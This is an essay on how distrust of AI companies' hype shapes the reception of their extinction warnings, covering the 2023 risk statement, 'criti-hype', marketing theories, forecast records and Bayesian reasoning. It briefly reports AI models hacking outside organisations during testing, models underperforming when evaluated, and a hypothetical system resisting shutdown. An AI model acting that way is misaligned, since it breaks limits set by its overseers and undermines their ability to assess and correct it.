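# How distrust of AI hype affects the reception of warnings about AI risk

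## What a warning about AI asks its hearers to believe

Many of the best-known warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) come from the people who build it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all signed a statement that AI carries a risk of human extinction, while their companies have gone on competing to make it more powerful. Many people already discount what frontier developers like these, the companies that build the most capable AI models, say about their products. Some of those people dismiss the executives' warnings as more salesmanship, while others fear the technology even more because of who controls it.

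A risk warning here means a public statement that AI may cause serious harm, made to prompt caution or action. Most risk warnings rely on a capability claim, which is a statement about what an AI system can do now or will soon be able to do. Capability claims are hype if they go beyond the evidence or if hearers believe they do. Scholars define hype differently. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) adopts a definition in terms of "misrepresentation and overinflation", which implies that the claim is wrong or exaggerated. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) counts any claim about AI performance that lacks proper empirical or theoretical support. By that definition, almost every forecast of future AI is hype when it is made, even if it later comes true.

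### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence. Its signers called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction is the clearest example of an existential risk, a term that also covers any equally permanent loss of humanity's future. According to the statement's preamble, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted everyone to know how many experts shared that concern.

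More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* the day it was released. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gave the most prominence to three chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The press release also listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook; and scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear technology.

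Many of the signers were academics with no product to sell, but critics were suspicious of the chief executives. Earlier that month Altman had asked the US Senate to regulate AI, and he had also backed government licences for the makers of large models. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quoted the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who pointed to the Center's opaque funding and wondered whether the campaign served the executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had earlier asked for rules and then taken part when legislators wrote them. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

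Another complaint was that the executives had not acted as if they believed their own warning. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued that if they thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. Doing so would have been a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because it is too expensive for someone who does not mean it. Signing the statement required little of the executives. An open letter two months earlier had asked for a six-month pause in developing the largest models, and Roose noted that few people at the leading laboratories had signed it. Even signing that letter was an imperfect test of sincerity, since Elon Musk signed it and the Los Angeles Times noted later reports that he was backing a chatbot of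 his own.

### Four parts of a warning

A risk warning has a capability claim, a claim that the capability could lead to harm, a speaker and a request. The 2023 statement is a single sentence that doesn't mention what any system can do, so hearers have to infer the capability claim, that some future AI will be strong enough to threaten the species. The harm is extinction, but the statement doesn't explain how AI would cause it. The speakers appear as a long list of names and job titles. The request is that AI risk become a "global priority". The organisers deliberately kept the request brief, and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. The brevity allowed people who disagreed about the particular risks and remedies to sign.

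Hearers can check some of these parts much more easily than others. Anyone can try a public chatbot, and in 2023 doing so gave people reason to doubt the statement. Griffin, in *The real reason companies are warning*, found it hard to see how the "prattle and babble" of ChatGPT could destroy the world. But a public chatbot is weak evidence of what the most advanced systems can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they release. Developers also know what data they used, which safety problems arose in training and how their models performed on internal tests. Replicating their work would cost an outsider hundreds of millions of dollars. Even outsiders with access to a model may still lack the specialist knowledge and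 software tools that developers use to study it, as *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) points out for legal disputes.

Developers also have limited knowledge of what their models can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many benchmarks don't measure the abilities they are meant to measure, and in experiments some models have performed worse when they were being evaluated than at other times. Someone who accepts a company's capability claim without checking it is therefore trusting its tests as well as its honesty, and flawed tests can mislead even an honest company.

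Nobody can check the harm claim by observation before the harm occurs. Veiga (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, that there is no widely accepted estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is or when it might come. Yet this may also be the part of the warning for which hearers least need to rely on the speaker. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), a survey of how people guard against misinformation, distinguishes accepting a claim because someone asserts it from accepting it because one sees that the argument is sound. To the extent that the step from powerful AI to disaster rests on argument, outsiders can examine it without any company's permission.

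Some sceptics disagree with the signers at this step but accept their good faith. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter published a week after the statement, the computer scientist Andrew Ng expresses respect for the signers and bafflement at their conclusion. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology comparable to electricity. They add, in a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes, that this "is not to understate its impact". They object to the picture of AI as something like a separate species.

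A hearer can look up a speaker's employer, shareholdings or funding, but sincerity is harder to check. Sperber and colleagues report that people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, even after training, so what a speaker gives up becomes important. Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over what he saw as irresponsible development and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at 10%. Testimony can deserve extra credit when the speaker gives something up to offer it, but *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) treats that credit as open to defeat by other evidence. A resignation is good evidence that a person means what he says, but much weaker evidence that he is right. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull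 the Plug, objected that Coxon had given little detail and no evidence for the 10% figure.

The request is the part of a warning that a hearer can examine in full, since anyone can ask what a proposed measure would do and who would gain from it. Lazar and colleagues examined the executives' regulatory proposals this way and concluded that the proposals would entrench the companies' power. The statement's organisers gained a broad coalition by proposing no measure, but this left out the part of the warning that the public was best able to judge.

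### Two kinds of distrust

According to Sperber and colleagues, a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, meaning that she has genuine information and intends to share it. Their example is Joan, whom you can generally trust about Japanese prints, though less so when she is selling one. She knows just as much about prints then, but she is an interested source, a speaker who gains if the claim is believed, whether or not it is true.

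People who distrust AI companies may doubt the technology's capabilities or the companies' motives. Capability doubt is the belief that the technology cannot do what its makers say. *Cutting Through the AI Hype* (Coyne, 2026), a University of Michigan brief for public service organisations, is a recent example. It argues that many claims about current AI products are really claims about future ones, and rest on an unfounded faith that human-level AI is near. Motive doubt is the belief that the makers speak in order to sell. Griffin is a clear example of motive doubt without capability doubt, since he called the statement something like a "reverse marketing campaign" and in the same article described the danger as "very real indeed".

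The two doubts affect different parts of an estimate of the danger from powerful AI, which can be treated as the chance that somebody builds a sufficiently capable system multiplied by the chance that such a system causes the harm. A hearer who puts these, for illustration, at one in two and one in five arrives at one in ten. If she then decides that the capability is mostly sales talk and cuts the first figure to one in twenty, her total falls to one in a hundred. Doubt about capability should therefore lower fear of powerful AI in anyone who reasons consistently, but it may leave fear of weak AI unchanged or even increase it. Coyne, for example, worries mainly about software that makes wrong and discriminatory decisions in hiring, lending and criminal justice, and software doesn't have to be superhuman to cause those harms.

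Doubt about a company's motives changes neither figure directly, but it weakens the warning as evidence. If the hearer thinks the company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger existed, the warning is no evidence either way, and she should return to what she believed before. If she had raised her estimate on the company's word, she lowers it again, and her fear falls back to where it started. It would fall further only if she believed that companies warn more readily when there is no danger, or that their endorsement of a claim is a sign that it is false. Some people do treat endorsement by institutions in general this way. *When Truth Misleads* (2026) describes hearers who trust mainly anti-elite sources and count agreement among media, government and universities as evidence against a claim.

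Doubt about motives can also raise fear, by way of the second figure. Someone who concludes that executives would mislead the public for money may also doubt that they will test their systems carefully. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and distrust of the companies was part of his reason for fearing AI. Lazar and colleagues likewise say that the greatest risks of technology come from the people who control it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites a German study in which people were wary of AI that they saw as controlled by unaccountable actors, even when they acknowledged its benefits. That finding concerns AI in general and may not extend to extinction risk.

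Writers often run the two doubts together, and the word "criti-hype" makes this easy. The historian Lee Vinsel coined it in 2021 for technology criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype", as *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) puts it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of emotion AI, software whose makers claim that it can read people's feelings. A campaigner who wants the software banned because it reads feelings too well has accepted that claim. Vinsel was writing about critics, but Jones applies the word to the industry's own staff, saying that they promote a product through alarming self-criticism, and also argues that there is no evidence for what they predict. Each charge needs its own support, because a motive to exaggerate gives hearers a reason to check a warning for exaggeration but doesn't show that the warning is exaggerated.

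### The bind

Checking a warning is difficult because the firms with the best evidence of danger also profit from a reputation for building powerful systems, and they hold most of the means of testing that evidence. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public sees. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Claude Mythos 5, had hacked into outside organisations during testing. A company that makes such a disclosure admits a failure, but it also shows potential customers how capable its models are.

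AI companies have commercial reasons to play down danger as well as to raise alarm. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that non-disclosure can conceal problematic practices. A frontier developer thus has reason to overstate its power and understate its carelessness. Specific admissions are also riskier for the company than general talk of doom, because the victim of a break-in, for example, could contradict a false account.

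Hearers who discount everything the companies say lose much of the available evidence, while those who accept it are trusting the companies to assess their own products. Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting on thin evidence may be useless or harmful, but delay may leave society exposed. Outside checks are only starting to appear. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside their laboratories, though Kalkar and colleagues already see disputes over publication threatening those evaluators' independence. An Illinois law will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

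### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether the speaker's motive matters at all. People who see the warnings as marketing think the speaker's commercial interest explains why the warning exists and makes it much less convincing. Their opponents reply that this interest doesn't make extinction any less likely, and that the case rests on arguments and evidence also put forward by people with nothing to sell.

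Past alarms also divide people. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that does not occur in the period given, and the cry-wolf effect is a weaker response to later warnings because of earlier false alarms. Sperber and colleagues cite experiments in which vervet and rhesus monkeys stopped acting on the calls of an individual that had raised a series of false alarms. Jones thinks the AI industry deserves to be ignored in the same way and lists predictions that failed, including Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years. However, the list mixes sales promises with warnings, and the 2023 statement gave no date for the harm, so it cannot yet have been a false alarm. Amodei did give a date in September 2026, when he warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies devoted more time to safeguards. If the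 companies do so and nothing happens, the two sides will disagree about whether the safeguards prevented a takeover or there was never a danger.

They also disagree about how far anyone outside the companies can verify a warning before acting on it, and about what the public should do in the meantime. How distrust affects public concern, by contrast, is an empirical question. Doubts about the motives behind a warning could raise or lower concern, and finding out which requires polls and message tests (studies that show people different wordings or speakers and measure how their views change).

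## The view that warnings of catastrophe are marketing

Lee Vinsel used the word "criti-hype" to criticize other critics who accept a seller's claims about a product's power and change only the verdict, from wonderful to terrible. According to a summary in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he later argued, in 2024, that academics who deplore the harms of technology tend to study the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet, and neglect the technologies that are hurting people now.

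Others besides Jones have applied the term "criti-hype" to the sellers themselves. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), an essay by Richard Seymour, applies it to an industry that says its own product could wipe out humanity. A Vice podcast page describes criti-hype as the claim that a technology could ruin us all, which people make "when they're selling something". This is a bigger accusation than Vinsel's, because a critic who repeats a false claim may only be careless. A company needs a reason to spread alarm about its own product, since frightening customers is not an obvious way to sell it. Critics of the AI companies have suggested that alarm impresses investors, distracts from harms the companies are already causing, and makes the company that raises it look like the one to trust and consult about regulation.

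### Danger as proof of power

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that fear could help AI companies raise money. AI is enormously expensive and its business model is still speculative, so the companies need a product that sounds powerful enough to justify the capital. In his view, nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation, and such a machine can "surely handle some work emails on your behalf". Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also argues that stories of AI agents "escaping" generate press and impress potential investors.

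Some warnings of danger make an AI sound more useful than others do. An AI that can break into a bank's servers is probably a good programmer, so a warning about hacking also advertises a skill. But an AI that ignores its instructions is a worse product. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling". To show how absurd the companies' behaviour is, he imagines in *Dear AI Companies* that Ford publishes a slick paper about its worry that its pickup trucks may burst into flames. Ford would lose sales, which is why businesses rarely publish such warnings. The investor theory requires investors to take a warning as evidence that the AI is powerful, rather than defective as a truck buyer would, and the AI companies' warnings give them grounds for either conclusion.

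Most of the evidence for this view is timing. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within two weeks in June 2026, both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown in frontier AI, released new flagship models and filed for initial public offerings (IPOs, a company's first sale of shares to the public). In September, Anthropic was seeking a $2 trillion valuation despite the calls for a slowdown, though Altman said a listing would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026). Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, and its shares jumped on their first day of trading, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News).

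The warnings plainly didn't keep investors away. It is harder to say whether they attracted any, because investors had other good reasons to buy shares in Anthropic, such as its revenue. That was running at around $65 billion a year by September, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

Share prices on Monday 14 September 2026 are some evidence against the theory that the warnings are marketing. Technology shares fell after AI executives called for slower development, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. Nvidia closed down 3.3%, Advanced Micro Devices 4% and Micron about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) noted that optimism about AI had been the main driver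 of stock market gains over the previous year, and the executives had given investors a reason to be less optimistic. However, these three companies make chips, and their sales depend on how fast others build AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares to fall. An investor could also dislike the call for a slowdown while finding the danger impressive. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* is more relevant because it covers the labs' own customers, and it reports that the pledges to slow down unsettled some of the startups that buy from them.

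Anthropic also put its warnings in its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling them shares. It told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The section on risks ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Companies list risks in a prospectus largely to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, so it would be an unlikely place to seek publicity. But lawyers include almost anything that might go wrong for the same reason, so the passage is only modest evidence that the company believes it. Still, Mills found no precedent in modern history for a company going to such existential extremes. Critics would have a much stronger case if they could show a company using the dangers to attract investors in private, or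 investors saying they bought shares because of the dangers.

### Drawing attention from present harms

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thinks the warnings serve as a distraction. In remarks to the BBC that appear in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she says companies are telling the public to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour. Marx makes a similar complaint and regards the companies' environmental damage as the greater threat.

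The fullest version of this view comes from AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, begins with the tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. Faced with evidence that smoking was harmful, they called for more research instead of fighting the findings directly, and other industries copied them. He argues that AI companies have a new strategy of talking up a future danger, which makes documented present problems, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small.

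Kayser-Bril's evidence is a change in what officials talked about. A US government document of 2016 and a European Commission document of 2021 discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the words of that May's statement on extinction. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months, by Kayser-Bril's account, she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act, then under negotiation. He also cites a precedent from 2013, when Elon Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory. Kayser-Bril says Musk did this to stop plans for high-speed rail in California.

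The order of events fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but also fits others. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, between the documents he compares, and officials may have started to worry about more powerful AI because they had just seen an example. He attributes the May 2023 statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but a nonprofit organised it and many signers were academics. He also has no evidence of a meeting like the tobacco industry's at the Plaza, and suggests that the AI executives probably never made a secret plan but saw that the story worked.

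Kayser-Bril observes that even the nuclear industry, which knows a good deal about catastrophic risk, always played its risks down. If tobacco and nuclear companies both found it profitable to minimise danger, commercial interest alone doesn't explain why AI companies would exaggerate theirs. Some of the people in charge of AI companies may be worried, which could explain the difference.

A guest on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 gave a smaller example in May 2026. A speaker at a political event had spent most of his time on doom and mentioned data centres and labour only in passing. Another participant had asked around Washington for an explanation and learned only that at some point he "became convinced that the doomers were right". This was a loss for anyone who wanted to hear about data centres. But the explanation describes a man who changed his mind, and people who do that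 usually change their priorities too.

If the theory is right, people who hear about extinction should care less about present harms afterwards, but message tests have so far found little sign that they do. Those tests measure individual readers, though. A legislature has limited time, so one topic can displace another on its agenda even if no member has stopped caring about the displaced topic. Records of what the companies lobbied for during the AI Act negotiations would be better evidence on that point.

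### The responsible company and its regulators

In July 2026 Anthropic ran a television commercial during a World Cup quarterfinal. It opened on a burning house. One voice asked whether AI could be trusted, another asked who would hit the brakes if necessary, and the picture cut to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The tagline was "There's hope in hard questions". Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, took the message to be that viewers' fears are valid and that Anthropic's leaders are the people losing sleep over them. The commercial gives critics a direct example of an AI company using the danger of AI in its marketing. It may not have worked very well, since it drew mockery online, and Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival, wrote that he had thought it was satire.

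Seymour finds the same reasoning inside the companies. His Jacobin essay explains why people would keep building something they think has a 10% chance of killing everyone: "The risk is the justification". The reasoning is that if conscientious people don't build it, someone worse will. He notes that fears of this kind were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind. By this logic, the more frightening AI is, the more important it becomes that the right company builds it first.

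Newport thinks that if AI companies believe their warnings, the only moral course is to stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are making millions of people anxious for the benefit of a few shareholders. But the companies could believe the warnings and also believe that stopping alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival. That second belief may be wrong, and it is very convenient for them, but a sincere person can hold it. A reader of Newport's blog also objected that oil companies in the 1970s knew their product posed grave risks and carried on. Those companies hid what they knew, while the AI companies are open about the risks, but the example does show that a company can keep selling something it knows to be dangerous.

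Critics disagree about whether the alarm is meant to bring about regulation or prevent it. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, says that executives want to scare lawmakers into passing rules that the companies get to write and that make life harder for smaller or foreign competitors. Lazar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the proposals of 2023. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute treats talk of dangerous AI as a narrative that helps to hold off regulators, and that critics had identified by the 1970s (it is known as "fear, uncertainty and doubt"). Both can be true if companies welcome some rules in order to avoid others. But if a critic counts both support for regulation and opposition to it as evidence of the strategy, the companies can't prove him wrong. It's better to ask of each bill whether the company supported it, and whether it would have cost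 that company more or less than its rivals.

Anthropic's prospectus suggests that its warnings have not won it much favour in Washington. The company told investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It listed possible investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for its staff. It was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, and President Trump had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel". The company said it still expected to continue its political advocacy. The warnings could be part of a plan to win friendly regulation, since plans can fail, but persisting after they have caused it this much trouble is more like what a company would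 do if it believed them.

### Sincere warnings that still sell

Several of these critics don't think the people giving the warnings are lying. Seymour doesn't doubt the sincerity of Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, or of Evan Hubinger, who stayed and put the chance of human extinction from AI in the next decade above 10%. Bode blames some of the alarm on engineers who read a lot of science fiction and scared themselves. When Coxon insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt, Serazio replied that it could be "*both* alarmist and advertising", and that the doomsday talk is part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

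This milder version is much easier to defend. It needs no secret plan, and evidence of sincerity doesn't touch it, so a resignation or a costly sacrifice is no reply. But it also says much less about whether the warning is true. A company that makes smoke detectors benefits from every news story about house fires, and houses do burn down. (The comparison is too kind to the AI companies, which are also supplying the matches.)

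The milder version does give hearers a reason for caution. Companies employ people with many different opinions and have some say over which of them speak in public. Seymour asks why a senior employee would make "an officially sanctioned, even approved" statement that his employer's work might end in extinction. If a company encourages the opinions that suit it and discourages the rest, the public can get a distorted picture even when everyone quoted is sincere. An employee who thinks the technology is overrated and keeps quiet about it would also add to the distortion.

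Serazio's research makes the case that warnings are marketing seem weaker in one respect. He studied more than 70 recent AI commercials and found themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Most people encounter AI advertising as an offer of help with everyday tasks, such as organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. Anthropic's use of headstones is unusual. Amodei, the company's chief executive, also played down the importance of messaging in an August reply quoted by Willison (2026), a month after the World Cup commercial. He wrote that a glitzy campaign would not win back public trust, that most people find promises of a cure for cancer deceptive, and that the fair criticism of AI companies is that they have so far failed to deliver the benefits they promised.

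### Whether the capabilities are inflated

Critics tend to accuse the companies of both bad motives and inflated claims. Bender calls the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", Marx compares the prospect of a hostile superintelligence to the plot of a science fiction film, and Bode says the engineers were spooked by "their own algorithmic card tricks". Unlike the accusation about motives, the accusation of inflated capabilities can be checked when someone has made a dated forecast.

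In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had predicted. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

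| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, as measured by the research group METR | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
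| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 (still awaiting formal validation when Todd wrote), and hundreds of other open problems by October |

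Forecasts underestimated AI's progress most in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Anyone who judged the two men by their reputations for hype would have wrongly sided with Marcus.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a less flattering record. Of the five predictions that the site had settled by August 2026, four had missed. Amodei had said that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of it. The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. However, the site collects the loudest predictions, five is a small sample, and a prediction that comes true a few months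 late counts as a miss. The two records therefore conflict less than they seem to. Executives do get their dates wrong, usually by setting them too early, but a listener would have done better to allow up to an extra year than to dismiss the forecasts.

People with no AI model to sell have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, described a very fast route to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as described, and later raised the figure to about 75%. If independent forecasters make much the same mistake as chief executives, salesmanship can't fully explain it.

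Todd had something to gain from this result, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. Several of his measures are benchmarks, which can overstate what a system does in ordinary use. Revenue is harder to dismiss because it comes from paying customers. He also notes that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, which is what he and most forecasters expected, and anyone who discounted talk of imminent economic upheaval was right to do so.

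This record matters a good deal for the charge of criti-hype, since the claims over these 18 months were mostly not inflated by much. Seymour's main objection is compatible with every row of the table, because it concerns a different step in the argument. He says in Jacobin that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that the extinction story turns a researcher's figure of speech into a real cause. But he allows that researchers may talk about an AI's goals because doing so predicts its behaviour well in the circumstances they have tested. If talking this way correctly predicts that a system will resist being switched off, its operators have a problem whether or not the goal is real.

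## The view that the danger does not depend on what companies say

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that arguing about the motives of AI executives is a poor way to find out whether AI is dangerous. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is likely to kill everyone. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the book's website, they answer "No" to the charge that AI leaders stir up fear for status and money.

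Yudkowsky and Soares reason that the danger depends on how very capable machines would behave. Such a machine might pursue goals that nobody intended, and it might be able to achieve them. If an executive mentions these possibilities in the hope of impressing investors, that doesn't make them less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that the danger would be no more real if talking about it lost money. An executive's incentives can help us decide how far to trust the executive, but we can learn little about AI from them.

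This view is correct, and it refutes the inference from "the heads of these companies are liars" to "AI can't be a severe threat". But the accompanying advice, to study the technology and ignore the press releases, is hard for most people to follow. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves also point to speakers they consider better than the executives, including Hinton, Bengio, whistleblowers, members of Congress, the late Pope and Lina Khan, who as head of the US Federal Trade Commission in 2023 put the chance that AI will kill us all at about 15%. If a speaker's motives have no bearing on the danger, it doesn't matter that these people have less reason to exaggerate. The list helps their case only if testimony counts as evidence, and then it matters who is testifying. Hinton and Bengio know the technology well. The Pope and Khan had no AI to sell, but they had to learn about it from others, possibly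 the companies.

### A fear older than the companies

Warnings about the danger of AI predate the leading AI companies, which counts against the claim that the companies invented the danger to sell their products. Yudkowsky was writing about it before DeepMind, the oldest of the leading laboratories, existed. He and Soares say that before Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI, they told the two men it seemed a foolish idea. They also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to build ever larger models. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

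This history rules out the crudest version of the marketing theory. Companies may still be using the fear now, since sellers can pick up an idea that began with disinterested people. The outside warnings are also less separate from the company warnings than they first appear, because several founders of the leading companies had heard the argument from the people who now cite the industry's alarm in support of it. Someone who hears both Yudkowsky and Amodei warn of catastrophe is partly hearing the same argument twice.

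Defenders of the warnings also ask why the richest technology companies have mostly avoided stoking fear of AI if fear sells it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly asked Musk in 2014 to tone down his warnings, and said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about the arrival of human-level AI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven.

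But these companies already had advertising, shopping, software or chips to sell, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors to fund a technology that barely existed. Fear could therefore help a young laboratory even if it did nothing for Microsoft. The contrast has also faded a little. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, but the chief scientist of its AI unit signed the employees' letter of July 2026.

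The timing of the warnings also used to count against the theory that they were marketing. Amodei published an optimistic essay about AI, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024, when Anthropic was raising money. Altman left extinction out of the concerns he listed for Congress in 2023, and said that November that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. If alarm attracted capital, both men had a reason to sound more alarmed. This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because in 2026 the companies gave some of their starkest warnings while preparing to sell shares.

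Some people who accept most of this make an exception for OpenAI. One online commenter pointed out that OpenAI began as a safety organisation, and thought Altman's conduct fit that of a man who used the fear of extinction to win funding and support, then played down the danger once safety got in the way of profit. The commenter doubted that most people who give warnings do the same. A defender of the companies' sincerity largely agreed that OpenAI had gained the most from the fear, but guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015. The commenter's theory explains the softer tone of 2023 and 2024 better than the claim that fear is always good for business. Even if the theory is right, everything Altman wrote in 2015 could still be true.

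Another argument that the companies are sincere is that safety work costs money. Companies pay for safety research and sometimes delay a release. OpenAI's founders also gave a nonprofit board the power to dismiss its chief executive, which the board used on Altman in November 2023, though he soon returned. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A pause can put a company behind its competitors. However, a company has good reason to pause after its models break into another company's servers, whatever it thinks about extinction. Safety research also helps to make a product that businesses will trust. The spending is therefore good evidence that the companies worry about some dangers, but weaker evidence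 that they worry about extinction, the danger in the 2023 statement.

### What a self-serving warning is worth

A distrustful listener still has to decide what to do with a company's warning, and can do so using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. The figures below are invented to show the method.

Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a new technology is dangerous. The firm that makes it warns 90% of the time if it is dangerous and 30% of the time if it is not. Out of 100 such technologies, 10 would be dangerous and 90 would not, so there would be 9 correct warnings and 27 false ones. Nine of the 36 warnings are correct, so on hearing one she should raise her estimate to 25%.

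Now suppose that alarm is good for business and the firm warns 90% of the time, whether or not the danger is real. It gives 9 correct warnings and 81 false ones. Nine out of 90 is 10%, which is where she started, so the warning gives her no reason to worry more or less.

| Firm warns if there is danger | Firm warns if there is none | Her estimate after a warning | Her estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
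| 90% | 30% | 25% | About 2% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 60% | About 5% | About 16% |

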